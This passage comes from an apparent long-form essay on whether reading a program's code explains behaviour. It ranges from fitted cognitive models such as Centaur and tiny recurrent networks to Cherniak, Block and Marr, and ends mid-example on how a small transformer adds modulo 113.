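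Rules that all grow the lizard can behave differently over the next thousand steps, just as doubling and adding can both give 1, 2, 4. When Mordvintsev and colleagues ran their automata for longer than in training, some patterns died out, some kept growing and some were almost stable. They then changed the training so that many runs started from the final patterns of earlier runs, which rewarded rules that keep the picture as well as grow it. Even so, three automata with the same training settings reacted quite differently when the researchers cut pieces out of the finished patterns. The lizard regrew well, although its training had never included damage. When the researchers added damaged patterns to the training, the automata became much better at repair.

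The learned rule is hard to read. Conway's rule for the Game of Life fits in a sentence, and a direct translation of it into a neural network needs only 25 weights, according to Quanta Magazine's *Self-Assembly Gets Automated in Reverse of ‘Game of Life’*. Mordvintsev used 8,000 weights, partly because learning to do a task usually takes a larger network than doing it. *ConwayNet* (2026) says that we can read an ordinary automaton's starting pattern and the structures it sustains off the grid, and that neural networks offer nothing comparable. In a neural cellular automaton, the lizard is visible on the grid, but most of what governs its growth is in the weights and the 12 hidden numbers.

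People can sometimes describe what a learned rule does on a larger scale. In the 1990s Melanie Mitchell, Jim Crutchfield and Peter Hraber used a search modelled on evolution to find rules that put every cell in a grid into the state that most cells had at the start. Each cell's updates depend only on its neighbours, so no cell can count the whole grid. Quanta Magazine reports that regions of live and dead cells grew or shrank until one kind took over. Mitchell calls this a really interesting algorithm, "if you want to call it an algorithm".

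For some later automata, researchers know the exact function because they chose it as the training target. *A Path to Universal Neural Cellular Automata* (2025) reports training automata to multiply matrices and to imitate, within the grid, a network that recognises handwritten digits. Checking that such an automaton multiplies correctly doesn't explain how its weights produce the answer.

Hartl, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *On Growth and Form, and Function*, found a way to control a learned rule even though they can't tell from its weights alone how it draws an emoji. They trained one coordinated change to the weights that stretches an emoji horizontally, and another that stretches it vertically. Applying more of a change stretches the emoji further, even beyond the sizes in the training data. The same change also works on quite different emojis, as long as their automata share a base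 network.

### Programs fitted to people's choices

With people, the record is a list of choices, such as whether to take $40 or a coin flip for $100. Most theories of such choices give each amount of money a value and each probability a weight, multiply each value by its weight, and add up the results for each option. The theories differ in how value rises with money and how far people exaggerate small chances.

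In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Joshua Peterson and colleagues had neural networks learn these curves from data. They collected people's choices in roughly 10,000 problems of this kind, far more than earlier studies had used. They began with networks constrained to fit the classical theories and then removed restrictions. The freer networks predicted choices better, largely because they could account for how people's valuation of one gamble depended on the other gamble on offer. The researchers then built a more readable model that mixes two value curves and two probability curves in proportions that depend on the problem. This model kept most of the improvement.

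Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, went from one kind of problem to 160 psychological experiments. They wrote out each experiment in ordinary language to make Psych-101, a dataset of 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. They then added new weights to Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, numbering 0.15% of those it already had. They trained only the new weights, to predict each person's next choice from the instructions and what that person had done so far. They call the resulting model Centaur.

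The score they use depends on the probability that a model gave to the choice a person actually made. They take the natural logarithm of that probability, remove the minus sign and average over all choices. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gives two options 50% each scores 0.69. For comparison, they tested Llama without the extra training and models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks:

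| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options, where the most similar training tasks had two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The scores in the first row imply that Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with about 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. The later rows matter more for working back from behaviour, because they test continuations of the record and not just more data of the same kind. Binz and colleagues also ran Centaur on its own choices in a task where people try to collect points from two options. It averaged 54.1 points, compared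 with 52.8 for people.

### What Centaur's critics say

Many psychologists were unimpressed. *Centaur: A model without a theory* welcomes the dataset but argues that Centaur has not faced severe tests and isn't constrained by the most basic limits of human cognition, so simple changes to an experiment, or absurd instructions, can make it behave in wildly implausible ways. According to a news report in Science (2025), critics found that Centaur could recall too many digits (people can usually repeat about seven) and respond with superhuman reaction times. These failures resemble the lizards that kept growing, since a model can fit its training record and still go wrong on questions that the record didn't settle.

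Other objections would apply even if Centaur never made such mistakes. *Centaur: A model without a theory* says that successful prediction doesn't imply successful explanation. According to *Not Even Wrong* (2025), Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms for how people think. It could probably model any data with some statistical regularity, whether or not the data came from people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that if we compare only outputs, a system that thinks and one that doesn't could appear equivalent.

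Binz and colleagues also have some evidence beyond choices. People tend to take longer when they are less sure what to choose, and Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variation in response times, against 77% for the specialised models. Training on choices also made Centaur's internal activity a better predictor of brain scans. But a model's uncertainty can match the difficulty of a choice without the model going through the steps that make people slow, and *Taming the Centaur(s)* points out that today's neural networks differ from brains in fundamental ways.

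Centaur was also much better at predicting human responses in economic games (64% correct) than those of an artificial player (35%). This shows that the trained model captures something specific to people, not just whatever makes any player predictable. The result doesn't answer the argument in *Not Even Wrong*, which is about what the same method could learn from other data.

The two sides disagree less about explanation than the titles of their papers suggest. Binz and colleagues call a model that predicts behaviour in many settings a first step towards a unified theory, and leave turning it into one to future work. They also give an example of how a model that nobody can understand could help researchers find an understandable one.

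In that example, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated them positively. The researchers gave the record to another language model, DeepSeek-R1, which suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, in a tie, follow the most reliable expert. As a program, this rule scored 181.7 on a measure of misfit that also penalises extra parameters, while Centaur scored 72.5. The researchers then examined the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule didn't. In all of them, people had chosen a product with fewer positive ratings that a more reliable expert had favoured. So they replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations. The new rule, which can be stated in one sentence, scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur.

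### Networks small enough to plot

Another way to keep a fitted program readable is to make it very small. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) fitted a separate network to each animal or person. Each network carries only a few numbers from one choice to the next and updates them after each result. In one task, monkeys chose between two options, one rewarded 70% of the time and the other 30%, and these odds swapped without warning.

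Psychologists usually model such a task with a program that keeps a value for each option. After each choice, the program moves the chosen option's value part of the way towards the result, which is 1 for a reward and 0 for no reward. If the value is 0.5 and the step is one fifth of the way, a reward raises it to 0.6 and no reward lowers it to 0.4. The higher an option's value, the more likely the program is to choose it next.

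Ji-An and colleagues compared their networks with more than 30 programs of this kind. The networks predicted the animals' choices better in every dataset, though sometimes only slightly. Two numbers were enough for the monkeys and for a group of rats, and four for mice in a more complicated task. In three tasks with human participants, the best networks carried 5 to 20 numbers, but those with two to four still predicted choices better than every hand-made program that carried as many.

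When a network carries a single number, a graph can show everything it does. The researchers plot the current preference against its change, with a separate curve for each combination of choice and reward. For a network that carries two numbers, they draw a map of arrows. On the map for one monkey, when an option failed to give a reward, its value moved towards the value of the other option. In the usual program, it moves towards zero. If the values are 0.8 and 0.3 and the step is one fifth, the usual program lowers 0.8 to 0.64, while this rule lowers it to 0.70. When the researchers added this rule to a hand-made program, the program predicted the monkey's choices nearly as well as the network did.

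They also tested this on known programs, generating artificial choices from several standard ones and fitting tiny networks to those choices. The best network predicted the choices as well as the program that had produced them, and it had the same number of changing values. Turing's pessimism therefore seems too strong for tasks this simple, though he had set up his program to resist prediction, which a monkey looking for juice is not trying to do.

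Fitting a tiny network takes a lot of data. It needed 500 to 3,000 choices from one subject to beat the simpler programs, and with much less data it did worse than they did. The researchers reduced this to about 350 choices for one mouse by training a large network on all the animals, then training the tiny one to imitate it.

### Searching for readable code

In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (2025), Pablo Samuel Castro and colleagues searched directly for programs that predict behaviour. A language model wrote variations on short Python programs, another program fitted each one to recorded choices, and the best became the starting point for the next round. People, rats and fruit flies had made the choices in tasks with changing rewards. For all three species, the search found programs that predicted choices better than the best ones psychologists had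 written.

A reader can treat each line of such a program as a hypothesis about the person or animal. But the search selects programs mainly for how well they predict behaviour, so a line may improve the score without having an obvious meaning. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) continued the effort to find readable programs of this kind, and *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) did the same for models of reasoning in both people and machines.

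In these studies, the best readable rules were nearly as accurate as less readable models. The weighted average matched a language model with 70 billion weights, and adding one line to a hand-made program brought its accuracy close to a network's. But psychologists had studied these tasks for years without finding either rule, and in both cases they found it only with the help of a more flexible model. Neither result proves that people or monkeys follow the rule, because another process could produce the same choices.

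The tasks are also very narrow. The animals repeatedly chose between two options for one kind of reward. Psych-101 covers much more, but most of it is about learning and decision-making, most participants came from rich Western countries, and every experiment had to be one the researchers could write out in words. Ji-An and colleagues say that one would expect to find small networks in tasks with two choices, and that their method may be hard to extend to more complicated tasks. None of these records includes a person deciding whether to change jobs, a choice most people make only a few times and for reasons no experimenter controls.

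## If a program decided as people do, would reading its code explain the decisions?

Suppose somebody found a program that decides as people do, even about changing jobs, and gave us the code. Whether we would then understand the decisions depends on what we mean by "understand". It can mean being able to predict the program's next decision, explain one it has already made, know in advance what a change to the program will do, or verify that the program will never do some particular thing. Even with a program of three rules, we may be able to do some of these but not others.

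### Three rules for changing jobs

This program compares the current job with an offer:

```
if the salaries differ by more than £5,000, choose the higher salary
otherwise, if the commutes differ, choose the shorter commute
otherwise, stay
```

Here are three jobs that it might compare:

| Job | Salary | Commute |
|---|---|---|
| Library | £30,000 | 10 minutes |
| Council | £34,000 | 20 minutes |
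| Bank | £38,000 | 30 minutes |

We can easily predict one decision if we know the current job and the offer. If the current job is at the bank and the council makes an offer, the program chooses the council, because the salaries differ by only £4,000 and the council is nearer. But to predict which job it will have next year, we would need a list of the coming offers, which isn't in the code.

To explain a past decision, we need a record of what the program compared. Suppose it has just chosen the library job. The reason was the commute if the old job was at the council, but the salary if the old job was in a shop that paid £20,000. With a record, we can explain even a move that nobody could have predicted because nobody knew the offer was coming.

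Without knowing any offers, we can verify that the program never chooses a job that pays over £5,000 less than the current one, because this follows from the first rule alone. It can return to a job it has left, though this is less obvious. It will leave the bank for the council and the council for the library, each time for a shorter commute. If the bank then makes an offer, it will go back there for an extra £8,000. If the offers keep coming in that order, it will cycle through the three jobs forever. Each move is easy to predict, but no line of the code specifies the cycle.

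Changing the program can also have unexpected effects. Someone who wants it to give salary a little more weight might lower the £5,000 to £4,500, which makes no difference to these three jobs. Lowering it to £3,500 reverses two of the three comparisons and ends the circle, so the program settles at the bank. Raising it to £9,000 also ends the circle, but the program then settles at the library.

### The program as a theory

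The case for reading the code is that every rule is in the text and a reader can check the steps one at a time. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) go further and treat a program as a theory of the behaviour it produces. They explain how somebody solved a problem by giving a program of exactly defined steps that generates the same behaviour, and they compare this to describing an electrical circuit with a differential equation. They want such a theory to predict performance, explain which processes produce it, and show how changes in the person or the task would alter it, but they don't include verifying that a person will never do something among its aims.

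One example is the Logic Theorist, a program that looks for proofs in elementary logic. Researchers gave it the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's work on the foundations of mathematics, and it proved 38 of them. Once it had proved a theorem, the program could use that theorem in later proofs. With the earlier theorems in memory, it proved Theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds. When the researchers erased them, it couldn't prove 2.12. When they restored only Theorem 2.03, it proved 2.12 in fifteen minutes.

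A reader who had only the code could hardly have foreseen these results, though they are fairly simple to explain afterwards. The proof of 2.12 took one step with all the earlier theorems available and three steps with only 2.03, and the time rose sharply with each extra step.

Newell and colleagues knew everything in the machine's memory at the start, because they had put it there. They admit they still couldn't predict in detail what it would do unless a person worked through the program by hand. But the machine could print the subproblems it had tried and the methods it had used on them, so they could trace a failure afterward.

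It is less clear how much the Logic Theorist explains about people. Its makers hadn't fitted it to human data. They point out that people, like the program, do better with hints and with problems in a helpful order. They answer the standard objection, that two systems can do the same thing by different processes, by saying that nobody had specified another program that could do the job. The only alternatives were exhaustive searches, which might have taken hundreds or thousands of years. This answer depended on a lack of other workable programs, which was unlikely to last.

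### Simon's ant

The program behind human decisions might be short. In *The Psychology of Thinking* (1981), Simon describes an ant walking home across a beach shaped by wind and waves. The ant climbs steep slopes at an angle and goes round pebbles, so its path is irregular and hard to describe. Simon attributes this complexity to the beach, not to the ant. A small machine with a few rules for slopes and obstacles might leave a similar track. Simon argues that people's behaviour also looks complicated largely because their surroundings are.

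The 1996 edition of the same chapter works through a puzzle in which each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5:

```
  DONALD
+ GERALD
--------
  ROBERT
```

In the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, with D fixed at 5, there are 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits. A person can avoid trying nearly all of them by repeatedly looking for a column that settles a letter and filling it in. In the rightmost column, 5 + 5 makes T 0 and carries 1. In the second column from the left, O plus E gives O, so E must be 0 or 9, and since T is already 0, E is 9. R must be odd because it is the last digit of L + L + 1. The leftmost column makes R larger than 5, and E has taken 9, so R is 7. Then A is 4, L is 8 and G is 1. The solver's jumps from one end of the sum to the other and back aren't written into the method but result from applying it to this puzzle.

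Simon's ant suggests that such a program might be simple enough to read but still hard to use for prediction, because to work out the ant's path from its rules, we would also need a map of every pebble.

Simon also limits his claim about people to thinking, leaving out "glands and viscera", and counts a person's memory as part of the environment. Leaving memory out of the program makes it shorter, but also removes much of what we would mention in explaining a choice. If a woman turns down the bank because her father once lost his savings in one, Simon would count her memory of that loss as part of the environment, not the program.

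### Rules of conduct and laws of behaviour

Even a short, complete program might contain nothing that a person would recognise as a reason. Turing distinguished rules of conduct, such as "stop if you see red lights", which people can consciously follow, from laws of behaviour, which are laws of nature as they apply to human bodies. If a traffic light breaks and shows red and green together, the rule doesn't determine what to do. Laws of behaviour could still cover that case, because they don't depend on anyone having thought of it.

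The job program consists of rules that a person could follow, and that person could truthfully give "the commute was shorter" as a reason for a choice. Another program might make the same choices by simulating the person's nerve cells. Its code would contain quantities such as the strength of an impulse, but no salaries or commutes. We could check every line and, given enough time, predict the choice without finding the reason the person would give.

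People can also be wrong about their own reasons, so the rules they say they follow may not cause what they do. Turing's distinction removes only one reason to expect familiar rules in the program behind human decisions, and doesn't prove that the program would be unreadable.

### Programs that outgrow their authors

Turing wanted to allow for machines that work even though their engineers can't satisfactorily describe how, because they built them largely by experiment. In *Why Programming Is a Good Medium for Expressing Poorly Understood and Sloppily-Formulated Ideas* (1967), Marvin Minsky, an artificial intelligence researcher at MIT, saw something similar happening to large programs. He was arguing against the belief that a programmer must know exactly what a program will do.

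He begins with a loop that computes square roots by Heron's method. He observes that each line is clear but that it takes mathematics to show that the loop ends with an acceptable answer. His listing also illustrates this in a way he may not have intended. In the revised version of the essay, the last line prints V, the remaining error, instead of R, the root. Although each step is clear, the program would print about −0.000006 when given 2.

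Minsky's larger example is Bertram Raphael's 1964 program, which answered questions about facts that people had typed in. It had to decide whether "has" meant "owns" or "has as a part". For "Dick has a chain", it checked whether its stored facts included a chain that was part of something and whether they included a chain that somebody owned. If they included only one of these, it chose that meaning. If people had typed in that a chain is part of a bicycle, but not yet that John owns a chain, the program interpreted the sentence to mean that the chain was part of Dick.

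Minsky compares this part of the program to a small court that weighs evidence when other parts consult it. When a program has many such courts that can also consult each other, its author knows the principles but has only a sketchy idea of when each court will apply them.

Changing such a program is even harder. Warren Teitelman's system let programmers type in changes as "advice" without finding the right place in the code. He used it on a puzzle about ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river, where cannibals eat any missionaries they outnumber. When his program let the missionaries get eaten, he added advice that made the part measuring progress reject the dangerous positions. But an earlier change might cause the program to skip that part in some situations, and the missionaries would still get eaten.

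Minsky writes that after enough patches of this kind, the programmer "begins to hope instead of know". When several people patch the same program, none of them understands all of it.

This describes what happens to busy programmers, and a careful reader might be able to learn more. Minsky himself mentions that a programmer could instead study the whole program and fix it properly. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak argues that nobody could do this for a program of the whole human mind.

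### How long would the program be?

Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, starts by listing what a human mind contains:

| Contents | Elements |
|---|---|
| Words and concepts | 100,000 |
| General knowledge | 100,000 |
| Goals | 100,000 |
| Memories of events | 2,000,000 |
| Visual patterns | 200,000 |
| Patterns for the other senses | 200,000 |
| Patterns of movement | 200,000 |
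| Total | 2,900,000 |

He estimates the number of words from the size of a college dictionary, about 50,000 entries, and doubles it to include concepts. For memories, he supposes that people learn something new every minute. A 70-year life has about 36 million minutes. He takes off a third for sleep and assumes that people forget nine-tenths of the rest, which leaves over two million. For visual patterns, he notes that a well-read person can learn 50,000 Chinese characters and that chess experts seem to recognise about 30,000 positions. He considers these estimates crude and thinks the total might be from one to ten million.

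He then compares the mind's program with the software for the missile-defence system that the United States was planning in the 1980s. Estimates of that software's length went up to about ten million lines, and Cherniak says the mind's program would be at least 100 times as long. That fits a figure he uses later, ten million elements of 100 statements each, or a billion statements. With only three million elements, each would need more than 300 lines. Reading a billion statements at one per second would take about 32 years without a break.

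Proving such a program correct looked hopeless. The computer scientist David Parnas, who had resigned from a missile-defence panel over the software's reliability, remarked that the programs he had seen proved correct were all well under 500 lines. Testing didn't look promising either. Cherniak cites studies that found about one error in every 100 statements even after proper testing. At that rate, a program of a billion statements would contain ten million errors.

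Besides length, Cherniak points to the way a program's parts depend on one another. A computer disk is larger than any program it stores, but we can test it by sampling because its parts are largely independent. A program with 40 yes-or-no decisions in a row can have about a trillion routes through it. Engineers deal with this by dividing software into separate modules, but Cherniak thinks a mind is hard to divide this way because beliefs bear on one another. Somebody who discovers that her employer has falsified its accounts may have to rethink her pension, her manager and her mortgage. A mistaken belief can lead to mistakes about other subjects in the same way.

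He also suspects that the mind is a *kludge*, an inelegant collection of special-purpose procedures, though he treats this as an open question. If the mind instead worked by a few general principles, we might be able to prove things about it, as logicians do about formal systems.

People must also rely on quick methods that sometimes fail, because they have too many beliefs to check every combination for consistency. Cherniak imagines a computer testing whether beliefs built from 138 independent statements are consistent. It goes through every combination of true and false, checking each one in the time light takes to cross a proton. If it had started at the Big Bang, it still wouldn't have finished. Better methods exist, but nobody knows one that is fast in every case, and people have far more than 138 beliefs.

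This makes verification hard, because we can't prove that a program is always right if it sometimes gives wrong answers. We would have to show that it goes wrong rarely enough in the situations that matter, and nobody has a list of those situations or an agreed standard for "rarely enough". This would be true even if the program were short.

### Which of Cherniak's premises have aged?

Much longer programs can now be proved correct. The operating-system kernel that Klein and colleagues verified is over 17 times the length that Parnas mentioned. Cherniak worried that a very long proof would be too unwieldy to convince anyone, but programs such as Coq now check every step, so people mainly have to trust the checker and the specification. A program of ten million lines is no longer extraordinary either, since the Linux kernel is several times as long.

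At the rate Klein's team worked, a billion lines would still take over two million person-years. The team found about one bug in every 54 lines, which also supports Cherniak's figure for errors.

Cherniak's inventory looks more dated. He assumed, as many researchers did then, that one could list a mind's contents as separate entries. The programs that now converse most like people have no such list, and most of what they have learned is in the weights of a neural network. He expected networks of this kind to make evaluation even harder.

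Cherniak thinks people could learn the general plan of a program for the mind, and that its smaller parts would be manageable where they separate cleanly. He doesn't claim to have proved that nobody could build or understand such a program. He also leaves open that a simpler program with a quite different structure might behave just as intelligently. That program might be easier to read, but it wouldn't necessarily explain how people decide.

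### Aunt Bertha in a table

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes an extreme case, a hypothetical machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. The number of possible conversations is finite because typing speed is limited. A team of programmers picks out the conversations in which one side's replies are all sensible, perhaps the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. The machine stores a suitable reply for every course the conversation could take and looks up the next one whenever a judge types something.

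The machine would talk as sensibly as a person for an hour, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever reply. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. He says Martians who processed information quite differently from us could be fully intelligent, but a machine that only looks up its replies is not.

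The machine's instructions are about as readable as a program can be, and anybody with the table could predict the next reply. But if Bertha says she dislikes the vicar, our only explanation is an entry in the table. Making her fond of him would require editing every entry where he might come up, and checking that she never swears would require searching the whole table. The table would need over 10^60 replies even if the judge could choose from only 1,000 sentences and typed 20 of them.

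McDermott (2013), in *On the Claim That a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test*, thinks Block dismisses the table too quickly. Given a program that worked as Bertha's mind does, another program could convert it into a table automatically, without a team of writers. McDermott argues that the table would then be an optimised version of the original, and that we should credit it with whatever mental states we credit to the original. *Behaviorism and psychologism* objects to a different step, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows its lack of intelligence.

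The table is a poor explanation whether or not it is intelligent. Converting Bertha's program into a table removes the steps that led to each reply, which are what we wanted to know about. A team of writers could also have produced the same table, so a reader couldn't tell from its entries whether anyone had ever modelled Bertha's mind.

Even response times wouldn't necessarily show whether a program computes its answers or looks them up in a table. McDermott points out that Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so a convincing table would have to store when to type each character. Timing can distinguish two ways of multiplying as long as neither imitates the other's delays.

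Nobody could build a table this large. A program small enough to exist would have to work out many of its replies, which might make its inner workings more like a person's. But both versions of Euclid's method are tiny, and they still reach the same answers by different steps.

### Clear at one level, obscure at another

David Marr, who studied vision in brains and machines, offers a way to describe what Bertha's table is missing. *Vision* (Marr, 1982) uses three levels to describe any machine that processes information. The top level, the *computational theory*, explains what the machine computes and why. The second level covers the algorithm and how the machine represents its data, and the third is the hardware. An earlier paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976), has four levels because it separates the mechanisms that carry out an algorithm from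 the hardware they are made of.

One of his examples is a formula for processing images. He believed that the retina does roughly what the formula describes, and Graham Nudd built his group a silicon chip that does it too. Here is a simplified version for a single row of an image, without the blurring that the full formula includes:

new = left + right − 2 × centre

If the brightnesses are 1, 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5, the four inner positions become 0, 4, −4 and 0. The switch from positive to negative marks the edge between dark and light. We can follow this arithmetic without realising that it finds edges. Knowing that it does tells us something important about both the retina and the chip, even if we don't know how either of them subtracts.

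Marr doesn't think the levels are completely independent. The task alone determines the computational theory, but the choice of algorithm depends on the hardware as well as the task.

A reader can follow every step of Heron's loop but, without recognising it, still lack the computational theory. The procedure for looking up Bertha's replies is just as clear, but the table contains no general account of what makes a reply sensible. With people, we are usually in the opposite position. We may know that a friend wants a shorter commute but have almost no idea how her brain compares two offers.

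Many psychologists hoped that the mind's program would be much easier to understand than a wiring diagram of the brain. Cherniak doubts it, because a program of a billion statements is not so different in complexity from a cortex of ten billion neurons (his figure). The genetic instructions for building a brain may be far shorter, at 10,000 to 30,000 typed pages by his estimate, but they contain even less about why a person left the bank.

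How much the code would explain therefore depends partly on what it represents. If it compares salaries and commutes, a reader with the code and a record of the offers can tell why the person moved. If it updates simulated nerve cells, the commute may still be the reason, but someone would have to discover that by studying the program, as Michel discovered the formulas behind the busy beaver's 47 million steps.

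## What does inspection of trained networks reveal?

The program for a human mind that Cherniak imagined doesn't exist, so nobody can look inside it, but the people who build language models can look up every number the models contain. Before we ask what a language model's code explains, we have to decide which of three candidate texts is the code.

### Three texts

A language model takes in text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a score. The *training program* starts with a network whose weights are random. It compares the network's scores with the token that comes next in some existing text, adjusts all the weights slightly to raise that token's score, and repeats this an enormous number of times. A second program runs the finished network by multiplying and adding numbers according to the weights, which are the third text alongside the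 two programs.

The first two can be short. In nanoGPT, a public implementation by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, about 300 lines of Python define the network and about 300 more train it. This code uses PyTorch, a much larger library, to do the calculus. Karpathy's llama2.c runs a trained network without such a library, in a single file of about 700 lines. Companies' programs are longer, partly because they divide the work among thousands of chips.

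The list of weights is much longer. nanoGPT can be used to reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights. Llama 3.1 70B, the model behind Centaur, has about 70 billion. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion. Reading a trillion numbers at one per second would take nearly 32,000 years, a thousand times as long as reading Cherniak's billion statements at the same rate.

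The program that runs the network resembles the procedure for looking up Aunt Bertha's replies, since it does the same thing whatever the weights are. If two models have the same design and one can write French while the other can write only Python, the whole difference is in the weights. We can therefore think of the weights as a program that nobody wrote, and of training as the process that produces it. Given the data and the random starting numbers, the training program determines the weights, much as Rule 30 determines its pattern, but people still have to run the training to find out what the weights are.

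Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, a programmer tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing proposed teaching a machine because writing the whole program by hand would take too long. He estimated that a program able to pass for a person in conversation might need about a billion binary digits. At his own rate of about a thousand a day, sixty people would need fifty years to write it, even if they threw nothing away. He suggested writing a program for a child's mind instead and then educating it, hoping that a child's brain had "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

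### Is it enough to understand the training?

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students learn to understand those lines, but nobody the two researchers know can say how the trained network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing at its millions of weights. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that for now we best understand a network through what the code specifies: its architecture (how its parts connect), its objective (the error that training reduces) and its learning rule (how the weights change).

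Their main argument is that a trained network may not compress into a short description. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Nobody knows a similarly short set of rules for Go. Object recognition may also lack a short set of rules, because the world is full of facts that don't follow from one another. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. A network that has learned such facts has to store them, so no short description of it can be complete. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote, researchers couldn't readily shrink a good image-recognition network below about 100,000 weights, and even the smaller networks weren't readable.

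They also give a practical reason, which is that knowing how a network learned lets someone build a different one for a new task, while the weights alone are of little use beyond the original task. They suspect the same is true of brains, and suggest that neuroscientists ask how a brain learns to work rather than how it works.

Researchers in interpretability, the study of the insides of networks, reply that the training program doesn't reveal what the network learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, says that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". With the same learning rule, nanoGPT produces something like Shakespeare if we train it on Shakespeare and something like Python if we train it on Python. Reading the training program wouldn't tell us whether a particular model has picked up a habit of giving bad medical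 advice. Reading the data might help, but no one can read everything that goes into a large model.

Part of this disagreement comes from different senses of "understand". The training program helps a reader predict what a change in training might do, but it doesn't help explain a particular answer. The argument about balloons shows only that a complete description of the network must be long. The network might still handle all those facts by a method that is easy to describe. For example, an encyclopedia contains millions of facts, but one sentence is enough to explain that its entries are in alphabetical order.

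Lillicrap and Kording set a demanding test for a good description of a trained network. The description must let us write an equally capable network directly, without training. They accept that someone may eventually manage this.

### A chip with every wire recorded

An earlier experiment gives some reason for pessimism. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the processor from an early Atari games console as if it were a brain. Others had photographed the chip and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, so a simulation could record the state of every transistor and wire at every moment. No neuroscientist has anything like this for a human brain. Engineers also know exactly how the chip works, so Jonas and Kording could compare their findings with the truth.

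Neuroscientists often damage part of a brain to see what the animal can no longer do. Jonas and Kording removed each transistor in turn and checked whether the chip could still start three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 affected only one or two games, so a researcher could claim to have discovered a "Donkey Kong transistor".

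This would be a mistake. The transistors form simple units, such as circuits that add two digits, and a particular game may happen to depend on one of them. The program that makes the game Donkey Kong is on the cartridge, not in the processor.

In another analysis, Jonas and Kording used the wiring diagram to sort the transistors into types, though the chip has only one physical type. They also examined the activity of single transistors and how activity varied together across transistors. They found plenty of structure, but they didn't recover what engineering students learn, which is that a processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and uses it to send numbers through an arithmetic unit.

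This shows that several popular methods fail to produce an explanation from a complete record, even when an explanation exists. The record is still useful, because one can simulate the chip perfectly from it. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors might have revealed more if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. A chip playing Donkey Kong does too many things at once. Researchers can arrange this simpler case with neural networks by training a small network to do only one thing.

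### Addition on a clock face

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add modulo 113. This means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the sum is 113 or more, so 70 + 60 gives 130 − 113 = 17. A programmer could write this rule in one line. The networks were transformers, the design behind today's language models, but with one layer and a little over 200,000 weights.

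The researchers trained the main network on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers. It soon answered all of these correctly but did badly on the rest, as if it had memorised a table. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, it began to get almost all the others right. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), somebody discovered it after going on holiday and forgetting to stop a training run.

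The network's method is easiest to see on an ordinary clock, which adds modulo 12. Each hour is 30 degrees, so to add 9 and 5, the hand starts at the top and turns clockwise 270 degrees for the 9, then another 150 for the 5. The total is 420 degrees. A full turn of 360 brings the hand back to the top, so it ends 60 degrees past the top, at 2, without a separate step to subtract 12.

The network has no hand to turn. It places each number on a circle and stores its position as two coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle. It can then find the position of the sum with two formulas from school trigonometry:

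cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B

For 9, the cosine is 0 and the sine is −1. For 5, they are −0.866 and 0.5. The formulas give:

cosine of the sum: 0 × (−0.866) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sine of the sum: (−1) × (−0.866) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.866

These are the coordinates of 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network scores each candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. On the clock, 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.866, and 8, directly opposite, scores −1.

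With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are only about 3 degrees apart. A wrong neighbour then scores 0.998, which is uncomfortably close to 1. The network avoids this problem by using five circles at once, with the numbers in a different order on each. Moving from one number to the next takes us 14 places round the first circle, and 35, 41, 42 and 52 places round the others. The right answer scores 1 on every circle, but a wrong answer that is close on one circle is usually far away on another. Here are the scores for the right answer and for the number just above it:

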